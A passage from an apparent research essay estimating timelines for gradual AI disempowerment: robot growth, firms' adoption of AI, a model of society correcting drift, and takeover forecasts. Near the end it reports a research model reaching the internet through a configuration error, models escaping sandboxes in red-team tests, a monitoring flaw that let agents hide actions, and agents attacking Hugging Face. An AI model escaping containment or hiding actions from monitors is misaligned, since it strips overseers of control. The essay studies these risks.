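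AI use is higher in some of the sectors that matter most. In May 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software, and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8 per cent nationally, according to Your AI Reference (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in those sectors and in professional services. Software companies are furthest along with agents. In the McKinsey survey, 31 per cent of respondents at technology companies said they had scaled agents in software engineering, compared with 10 per cent of all respondents.

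Finance has already handed many decisions to software. By industry estimates, high-frequency trading programs went from about a fifth of American share trading in 2005 to about three-fifths in 2009. Firms could switch without rebuilding factories, and a trader who insisted on approving every order would have been too slow to compete. Military commanders face similar pressure. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in use since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. In both cases, people gave the machine a narrow task and decided in advance what it could do.

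Software affects every other sector because changes can reach millions of users overnight. AI development could have an even larger effect by improving the systems everyone else uses, although automating AI research is mostly relevant to the chance of a faster takeover.

The stories differ in how widely AI has to spread. Critch's production web could begin with finance, software and management at large companies, where the time for adoption to rise from 10 to 90 per cent looks closer to six or seven years than to twelve. Christiano's drift could also begin in a few powerful institutions that chase measurable targets. The wage collapse that weakens people in Kulveit and colleagues' account would happen only if AI replaced work across most of the economy, including at small firms that have barely started using it and in physical jobs that will have to wait for robots.

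## How fast machines can replace human physical labour

A society can let AI systems in data centres set its budgets, draft its laws and choose its suppliers while people still do the physical work for wages. An economy that could run without people would also need machines that can mine ore, build power stations, repair cables and make more machines, including the chips that control them. The time needed to build such an economy depends on how fast those machines can multiply.

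### The growth loop

Robots and factories can multiply because they can make the parts they are built from. Suppose an economy's equipment is worth 100 and can make new equipment worth 110 in a year. If 10 of that replaces worn-out equipment, the total doubles in a year. If people consume half the output, only 45 is left for growth after replacement, and doubling takes almost two years. Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured.

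*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applied this reasoning to the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines replaced all human labour, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumption, output would double every 20 months. The tables describe American production in 2017, so the estimate assumes no new technology beyond the AI.

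A single robot could pay for itself in much less than a year. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour earns back its price in about six weeks. But its owner can't buy a second robot until someone has built it, and the yearly doubling also includes the steelworks, power stations and machine tools needed to make robots.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. *The industrial explosion* divides it into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year using today's physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology lets tiny machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows. *When will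 AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doublings.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the robot population could double within months, and cites living things as evidence that even faster growth is physically possible. Duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. But duckweed takes its materials directly from water and air, whereas a robot factory needs motors, magnets and chips from a long chain of suppliers. A yearly doubling is therefore easier to defend, but it is much slower than the nine-hour doublings of Critch's self-copying factories.

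Robots also have to build their replacements before they wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a condition for the stock to grow by itself:

(*r*/δ) e^(*Ka*) > 1

Here *r* is the number of robots that each robot builds in a year when there are very few of them, δ is the fraction that wears out each year, and *a* is the size of the stock. *K* measures how much a larger stock helps or hinders production. Suppose robots last five years on average, so δ is 0.2, and each one initially builds 0.1 robots a year, so *r* is 0.1. The left side is then about 0.5, and the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If *K* is positive, growth becomes self-sustaining once the stock is large enough to double each robot's productivity. If *K* is negative, perhaps because materials run short, even a fast-growing stock eventually levels off.

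### The economists' objection

Many economists expect far slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" hold production back, because output depends heavily on the tasks that improve least. For example, software makes up roughly 2 per cent of American GDP. On this view, unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before. According to a summary by Princeton (2026), automation can also leave less capital for each task, because machines have to cover more tasks.

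Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes the paper as finding that output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply whose author expects at least 30 per cent. At 13 per cent a year, an economy doubles in just under six years, and at 30 per cent, in a little over two and a half.

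The main question is whether people will still have to do some essential tasks. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That assumes the workers can learn the task. A million former drivers would be little help if the remaining task were maintaining chip-making equipment, unless AI could teach them quickly.

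The two sides also measure different things. GDP includes services such as teaching, nursing and haircuts, which a machine economy doesn't need, while Binder counts physical output. GDP could therefore grow modestly while the number of robots doubled every year or two. Physical output is the more useful measure for the structural stories, because they are about an economy that no longer serves people.

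### Energy, chips, materials and permits

Electricity is likely to be one of the slower inputs. In Binder's simulation of the build-out if AGI arrived today, generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. That might be enough to power the robots themselves. If 3 billion robots each used 500 watts on average, they would need 1.5 terawatts, a bit over two-fifths of current world generation. The computing behind them could easily need another 1.5 terawatts.

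Chips are a small share of a robot's cost, and Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the growth rate. But a chip shortage could still delay robot production. A leading-edge chip factory takes roughly three years to build and equip, and only one company, ASML, sells the most advanced lithography machines. Robots would also compete with data centres for chips.

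Most minerals are plentiful enough for a much larger economy. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after output has grown severalfold, and heelieves that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Shortages of particular materials could matter sooner. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian news report, lists limited supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets among the unsolved problems of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

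Permits could take longer than construction. The typical American power project completed in 2023 had requested its grid connection about five years earlier. Binder thinks regulation can slow an industrial explosion but probably can't stop it, because places that ban robots would lose out to places that allow them. This argument is more convincing over a decade than over two years, because an industry that moves abroad has to rebuild its factories and power supply.

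### Robots in 2026

So far, robot numbers are growing at an ordinary industrial pace. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, but the stock grew by about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies that annual installations will grow by about 7 per cent a year from 2026. China's stock has grown faster, doubling from 1 million to 2 million between 2021 and 2024 (China Daily, 2025).

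Most of these machines are arms that repeat a narrow set of movements. Humanoids might eventually do a wider range of work, but companies sold only about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). It also reports that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data, and that carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per factory.

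Manufacturers are building capacity well ahead of proven demand. Tesla has installed most of a production line in California that could make a million Optimus robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). *대량 생산은 테슬라가 먼저 ‘포문’* (하, 2026) reports that the South Korean carmaker Hyundai aims to make 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028, and that the Chinese company UBTech has opened a plant designed for more than 10,000.

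Tesla took 46 days to dismantle the car production lines that had occupied the space where it will build its Optimus robots, but it expects to need at least a year to reach full output. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that deliveries to outside customers should begin around the end of 2027. The robot's hands, AI and durability all still need work. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company has to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, each one would have to build at least one replacement in that time to keep the stock from shrinking.

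### Nine doublings

The world has about 5 million industrial robots and roughly 3 billion workers. Matching them one for one means multiplying the number of robots by 600, which takes about 9.2 doublings (log₂ 600). If the doubling time stays constant, the total time needed is about 9.2 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Basis for the pace | Years to match 3 billion workers |
|---|---|---|
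| 8 years | World stock in 2025, growing at 9% a year | 74 |
| 3 years | China's stock, 2021 to 2024 | 28 |
| 2 years | Binder's estimate without fossil fuels | 18 |
| 1 year | *The industrial explosion*, with full automation of mental work | 9 |
| 3 months | An illustration of doubling in "months" | 2.3 |

The bottom three rows start only when AI can do nearly all human mental work, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing.

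Matching robots to workers one for one overstates the task. A robot that runs almost all week works about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour job, which saves two doublings. Many of the 3 billion workers have desk jobs or provide services that a machine economy wouldn't need. If 100 million robots were enough to keep such an economy running, reaching that number would take only a little over four doublings. Factories can also switch products. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, and building that many robots instead would achieve more than four doublings in one year.

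But the calculation also starts from the wrong machines, since a welding arm can't repair a roof or lay a cable. Reaching 3 billion humanoids from the 7,000 sold in 2025 would take almost 19 doublings. The early ones could be quick. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to The Straits Times, so annual shipments would double about every 13 months. Later doublings would be harder because they require new mines and power stations.

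Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Growing from 50 million to 3 billion takes about six doublings. If each doubling took a year, the number of robots would reach 3 billion about a decade after AGI. That seems a reasonable central estimate if the input-output calculation is roughly right. But if one essential input doubles only every four years, the last six doublings alone would take 24 years.

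### People as the hands of AI

AI could direct human workers until robots are available. It might watch through a camera and talk a beginner through repairing a pump, or reschedule work on a building site whenever a delivery is late. *The industrial explosion* suggests a tenfold increase in output, which seems high for work that depends on muscle or on concrete drying, but even a doubling would help automated firms build what they need. Binder likewise thinks factory employment might rise during the early investment boom.

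This could supply the labour, but it would still require people. Wages for manual work might even rise, and workers could threaten to strike. But if AI can train a replacement in an afternoon, a strike works only if nearly everybody joins it.

History suggests that being needed gives people some leverage but doesn't guarantee them a say. Medieval English lords depended on peasants for almost all physical work, yet peasants had very little influence over the government. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the population in 1348 and 1349, surviving labourers won higher wages despite a law meant to prevent it. They had this leverage because labour was suddenly scarce, whereas having AI direct workers would tend to make skilled labour less scarce.

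### Which milestones have to wait for robots

The effect on the four milestones from the first section is uneven.

| Milestone | Does it have to wait for robots? |
|---|---|
| Broad replacement | Only in manual jobs |
| Dependence | No, because payments, deliveries and public services can come to depend on software alone |
| Point of no return | Not always, but people keep a physical means of resistance until robots arrive |
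| Visible end | Yes, if it means human extinction or an economy without people |

The point of no return is the hardest to judge. While people still run the power stations, they can physically switch off the data centres. To do so, they would have to agree that something was wrong and accept losing everything the data centres controlled. In Christiano's proxies story, people may never agree because the official numbers look good, so the drift can pass the point of no return while humans still do all the physical work. Robots become essential only when machines use force to defend their position.

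Critch's companies could also hand their management over to AI and trade with one another before they had many robots. But they would still depend on human miners, builders and electricians, so the network could not become fully self-sufficient until machines replaced those people too.

The need for human physical labour delays gradual disempowerment more than it delays the other failure stories. Office workers could lose their bargaining power early, but governments would still need human soldiers, police officers and repair crews. That need could last about ten years longer if the number of robots doubles every year, and for decades if it grows more slowly. But it may protect only the people in those jobs, since a government could pay them well and neglect everyone else.

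## Whether people can notice and correct the drift when it speeds up

As long as machines need human electricians, miners and soldiers, people keep some power to change course. In all three stories they fail to use it, or use it too late. A shorter timetable could make that failure more or less likely, and there are reasonable arguments for each.

### Two opposite claims about speed

Slow change may be more dangerous because people get used to it. No single step seems worth fighting over, and the people who know how to run things without AI eventually retire. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has also argued that the slower things change, the harder it is to tell a grab for power from ordinary growth. Founding a company or a political party, for example, could be either. If the same events took three years instead of thirty, people would lose their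 jobs and influence within a single term of government, and many more would object.

But change may happen faster than institutions can respond. Elections come every few years, and a major law can take just as long to pass and then spend years in the courts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that most work on the problem can wait because the change is gradual, so people will understand it much better once it starts and will be able to respond more effectively then. That argument is much weaker if everything happens in three years.

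Duvenaud thinks that evidence of faster change "would be a good objection to the plausibility of this scenario". He describes the paper as about a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation. Presumably society would drift less in a shorter period, unless the drift sped up as well.

### A small model of correction

A simple model helps to test both claims. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real society. Let drift be the gap between what institutions do and what people would want them to do. It grows at a rate λ, so over τ years it multiplies by e^(λτ). Every τ years people complete one correction cycle, in which they notice the problem, decide on a response and carry it out. Each correction removes a fraction *c* of the drift. Over a full cycle, the drift therefore multiplies by

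e^(λτ)(1 − *c*)

People contain the drift only if each correction leaves less of it than the previous correction did. If each correction removes half the drift, they succeed when the drift takes longer to double than the time between corrections (τ).

| Drift doubles every | People correct it every | Growth between corrections | Change over a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
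| 4 months | 2 years | × 64 | × 32 |
| 4 months | 2 months | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |

In the second row, drift grows twelve times as fast as in the first but people respond no faster, so they lose control immediately. In the third row, people also respond twelve times as fast, and the result is the same as in the first. As in the first section's twenty-year example, speeding up both equally changes only the dates, so the outcome depends on how much drift speeds up relative to people's responses.

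Making corrections bigger is a poor substitute for making them sooner. If drift doubles every four months and people correct it once every two years, they have to remove more than 98.4 per cent of it each time to contain it. They might also lose the power to correct it before they first try. If that happened when drift reached ten times its starting size, they would lose it after just over 13 months, almost 11 months before the first correction.

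Figures on business adoption give only a rough idea of where the danger might begin, because firms can use AI without drifting. At the recent continuous growth rate of about 0.5 a year, the share of American firms using AI would double in about 1.4 years early in the adoption curve. If drift grew at that pace, a correction that removed half of it every two years would not be enough, because drift would still grow by 36 per cent over each cycle. The same correction every year would shrink drift by 18 per cent a year.

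The model probably overstates how well people can correct the drift. It assumes that drift doesn't return once people remove it, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy, the state and culture pull one another off course, so rich companies could undo a political reform. People may also overestimate how much drift they are removing. If they think they are removing half of it but remove only a fifth, the drift grows by 13 per cent a cycle even in the slow case.

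### Habituation against backlash

In the model, habituation would lower *c*. Suppose that people start by removing half the drift at each correction, but that this share falls by one percentage point a year as they get used to the new arrangements or forget the old ones. Uncorrected drift doubles every four years, and people correct it every two. The drift shrinks for about 20 years, to roughly a fifth of its original size. Then the corrections become too weak to offset its growth, and by year 42 the drift is larger than it was at the start.

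If drift and correction both become twelve times faster but habituation doesn't, the same 21 corrections fit into three and a half years. By then people remove 46.5 per cent of the drift each time, down from 50, and the drift is still shrinking. So fast change can favour people, provided they also respond faster. A backlash therefore helps only if it makes corrections come sooner. If people still respond every two years, even an angry public that removes 95 per cent of the drift each time falls behind, because the drift more than triples from one cycle to the next despite the correction.

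Some kinds of habituation are slow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that culture often changes radically because an older generation dies off, which can't happen in a few years. But a person can evidently come to rely on a machine very quickly, even if a whole society takes decades to forget how it managed without one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. The robots gave the children a sense of security when their mothers were away.

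Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual stories leave out most of the resistance people would put up. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe plenty of feedback that makes the harm worse but none that holds it back. He expects AI to divide people as it enters care, education and friendship. Some will become attached to it and defend it politically, alongside everyone whose living depends on the AI industry. Others will fight it out of what psychologists call reactance, the motivation to regain a valued freedom that people feel they are losing.

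Reactance supports the idea that fast change provokes resistance, since a sudden loss is easier to notice than a gradual one. But resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods and began breaking machines in 1811. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the army helped put down the movement. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces enough to prevent a revolution, which is why they give resistance little space.

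Another of Jedlička's examples went better for the workers. American screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI, and in September they won a contract that limits how studios can use AI to write scripts. They succeeded because the studios still needed writers. As automation removes that leverage, *c* would fall, however long the change took, so one early correction may be worth several late ones.

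It is very hard to predict when a backlash will come. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person had needed two other rioters instead of one, the first would have rioted alone. A survey would have found almost no difference between the two crowds.

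People could also respond before the change arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it. A forecast of disaster could then prevent it. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would decline quietly, but a much weaker reason to think they would win, since he says that the mechanisms he describes could take years or decades and that a failed revolt might leave the existing order stronger.

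### Whether AI advice could shorten the cycle

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might notice problems sooner if they had trustworthy AI to ask. If AI systems reliably served their users, those users could ask where a new way of running a company or a government would lead, and reject it if they would lose control. They wouldn't need a treaty, because each shareholder or minister has a selfish reason to ask. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

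*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports two of Shulman's points about the earlier stories: a few powerful actors could bargain with one another, and half-aligned AI might not last. The leaders of the main AI companies and states deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who cheats. They could also put millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, to work on any remaining misalignment while the drift continued.

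Duvenaud replied that even a perfectly loyal AI representative might not be able to solve a problem that involves everybody. He imagined several neighbouring powers in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also race to make threats they couldn't take back, or the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated deal because they feared losing out later. He wasn't certain which would happen. He thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and on how much they would have to give up to cooperate. If they would have to give up a lot, people may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

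One likely difficulty is checking promises. Before a country could trust another country's AI, its own AI might have to inspect the other system's code and training data. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the other country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets and it couldn't rule this out without first inspecting that AI.

Jan Kulveit raised a different difficulty in his reply to those notes. He expects the AI inside an institution to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British government still acts in the king's name, but he has little say in what it does. Another commenter objected that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later rulers gave up much of their power because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. If this is the right comparison, the people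 at the top would resist early and openly, and the story would no longer be gradual.

Leaders may also prefer not to hear the warning. In trying to construct the strongest version of the story, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI companies might stop offering systems that give unwelcome advice, because such advice makes the companies look bad and many customers prefer flattery. Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations is consistent with this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that this version is coherent but unlikely, because AI has to be accurate about things people can check, which may make it more honest in general, and companies have good reason to want truthful systems for themselves.

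Mowshowitz thinks asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment could work as a fallback. He worries most that people will first do something irreversible, such as making extremely capable systems available to everyone, so that even excellent advice could come too late.

Even perfect advice speeds up only part of the process of noticing and correcting drift. AI can help with drafting as well as noticing. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* argues that it could help legislators gather the views of far more constituents and write detailed bills without relying on lobbyists. But hearings, votes, notice periods and appeals exist partly to give people time. Suppose a correction takes 24 months, including 9 for steps like these. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the correction still takes 10.5 months. In that time, drift that doubles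 every four months would grow about sixfold.

If each correction removes half the drift, people would have to notice and correct it in under four months each time to contain it. Governments can move that quickly in an emergency, but they usually do so by skipping the steps that let others object. An emergency power over AI could itself weaken the public's control over the state.

### How quickly people have responded so far

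In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began on about 20 September, the day of the incident. In July, by its own account, OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

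AI caused the problem that OpenAI corrected in September, but it also helped people respond faster. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and used its strongest models to try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training.

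The same exercise uncovered a much slower correction. The agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was dangerous. But they hadn't released a new version, so most users went without the fix for more than six months.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much a correction has removed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.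 The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

Responses through laws and contracts have taken much longer than OpenAI's did. The last column of this table shows how much the drift would grow during each response if it doubled every four months.

| Event | Response | Days | Growth in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model reaches the internet, September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training | About 0 | None |
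| Agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 9 | × 1.05 |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | 258 | × 4.3 |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Screenwriters' strike ends with limits on AI | 301 | × 5.5 |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | 976 | × 259 |

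China's government acted almost four times as fast as the European Union. Jedlička expects such differences to persist because governments inherit different institutions. These differences could help, since a country that responds early gives others an example to copy. But China was quick partly because its government faces little opposition, so its speed is not evidence that the public there could correct the state.

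OpenAI could stop the same day because it owned the system, needed nobody else's agreement, and faced an obvious breach. Stopping a structural failure would require thousands of companies and many governments to give up AI that was making them money. Mowshowitz considers this far harder than pausing AI development. Every response in the table also followed an event people could see, and Christiano's proxies story may not include such an event.

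## Whether a faster takeover would come first

A structural failure needs time, even if only a few years, and in that time one AI system or one group of people might become strong enough to overrule everybody else. The winner would then set the terms on which companies compete and decide how much influence voters and regulators have. A takeover like this could therefore prevent a structural failure that might otherwise have happened within a few years.

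### The time available

A structural failure can begin once organisations have broadly handed work over to AI. To happen first, it has to pass its point of no return before any actor, whether a machine, a company or a government, can override all the others.

AI forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, so they don't measure this window directly. The window opens some time after AI becomes able to do a fifth of all jobs, because employers still have to adopt it. It may also close some time after superintelligence arrives, since a system without robots or soldiers might need a while to overrule a nuclear power.

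Suppose AI takes four years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs to being superintelligent, and turning superintelligence into decisive power takes another year. If employers need two years to adopt AI for that first fifth of jobs, the window for a structural failure lasts three years. If they need six, the window never opens, because the takeover happens before they finish. Slow adoption, which people usually find reassuring, makes a takeover more likely to come first if the laboratories are moving fast.

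### Estimates of its length

The first section took its estimates of three years for the step from 20 to 100 per cent of jobs, and another year to superhuman systems, from Tom Davidson's 2023 model. The model starts from "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in software. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought the step from 20 to 100 per cent could take between ten and a billion times more effective compute, most likely around 10,000 times more. In the model, AI shortens the wait by attracting investment and doing some of the research.

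The model's dates now look too late. Davidson guessed that investors would fully recognise AI's importance in about 2034, and in 2023 Alexander already thought that was far too late. The model's durations depend less on that guess, but they still rest on rough judgements about the size of the gap.

Davidson explained why the last stretch could be so short in a post for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a huge number of copies. GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second over four months. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10¹² operations. The same chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each.

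Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training then takes 100 times as much computing power but running the model takes only ten times as much, so the number of copies a company could run grows tenfold. Two generations after GPT-4, it could run 30 million. If each copy matched one of the company's 300 or so researchers, its research workforce would grow 100,000-fold. Davidson's best guess was that it could then take less than a year for AI to become able to overthrow humanity, without any break in the trend. But today's models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the real increase in the workforce could be much smaller.

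AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time between two milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The second is superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from the first to the second would take less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three.

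| Estimate | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI that can do 20% of jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | About 4 years |
| Davidson in Planned Obsolescence | AI as good as expert AI researchers | AI that could overthrow humanity | Under 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |

If a structural failure took three years from the arrival of the automated coder, Lifland's figures imply a 40 per cent chance that it would have enough time before superintelligence. If it took one year, the chance would be 70 per cent.

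*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead estimates the pace of technological progress as a whole. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of progress in a decade even without a loop in which AI improves its own software, and perhaps in a few years. This estimate doesn't settle whether anyone would take over, since such a decade could include a structural failure, a takeover, or both.

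### Why the forecasts are so wide

Much of the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's model comes from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the research, its taste keeps improving, but new ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 per cent each took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

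The difference becomes large after a few doublings. Suppose the first takes six months. If each takes 20 per cent longer than the last, ten doublings take 13 years. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take about 19 months, and any number of further doublings would fit into the next month, though in practice the limits of intelligence or computing power would end the process first. The full simulations add more chips over time, so the slow case would take less than 13 years.

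In August 2026 AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, because a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better software. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Regulation or a pause by the companies would therefore lengthen the window beyond these estimates.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

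The short estimates rely on AI helping to build better AI, and there are plenty of signs that it has begun to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

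But researchers can write more code and spend more on AI without making discoveries any faster. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A METR study that measured the effect found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part.

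AI agents have also had mixed results when working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

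*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot can be very useful on its first day in an orchard and add little afterwards, so a burst of early progress is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI Futures Project first used the growth of this horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption in that forecast, about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. It also costs far more to create long tasks and to time people doing them. Daniel Kokotajlo worried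 that METR would have largely given up on measuring horizons by 2027, which could leave nobody able to tell steady growth from explosive growth.

By August 2026 Kokotajlo's group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. His median estimates were that AI currently doubled coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04 times, the same method would give the spring of 2030. A large error in the estimate of today's speed-up thus moves the date by only about two years, provided the growth rate is right.

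If the recent trend continues, half of all firms would be using AI to replace human work around the middle of 2031. If an automated coder arrived in May 2028 and superintelligence followed within three years, superintelligence would arrive slightly earlier, by May 2031. AI that capable would probably speed up adoption, but the broad loss of wages that Kulveit and colleagues describe might barely have started by then.

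### How strong the loop is

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, that happens when

return on research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

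They put the first number at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and put the third number at 6.5. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

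The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity really rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

This result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If the true gain is twofold, each point adds only about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold under either estimate of algorithmic progress.

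The loop also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a METR (2026) note on the work, two co-authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and called their calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

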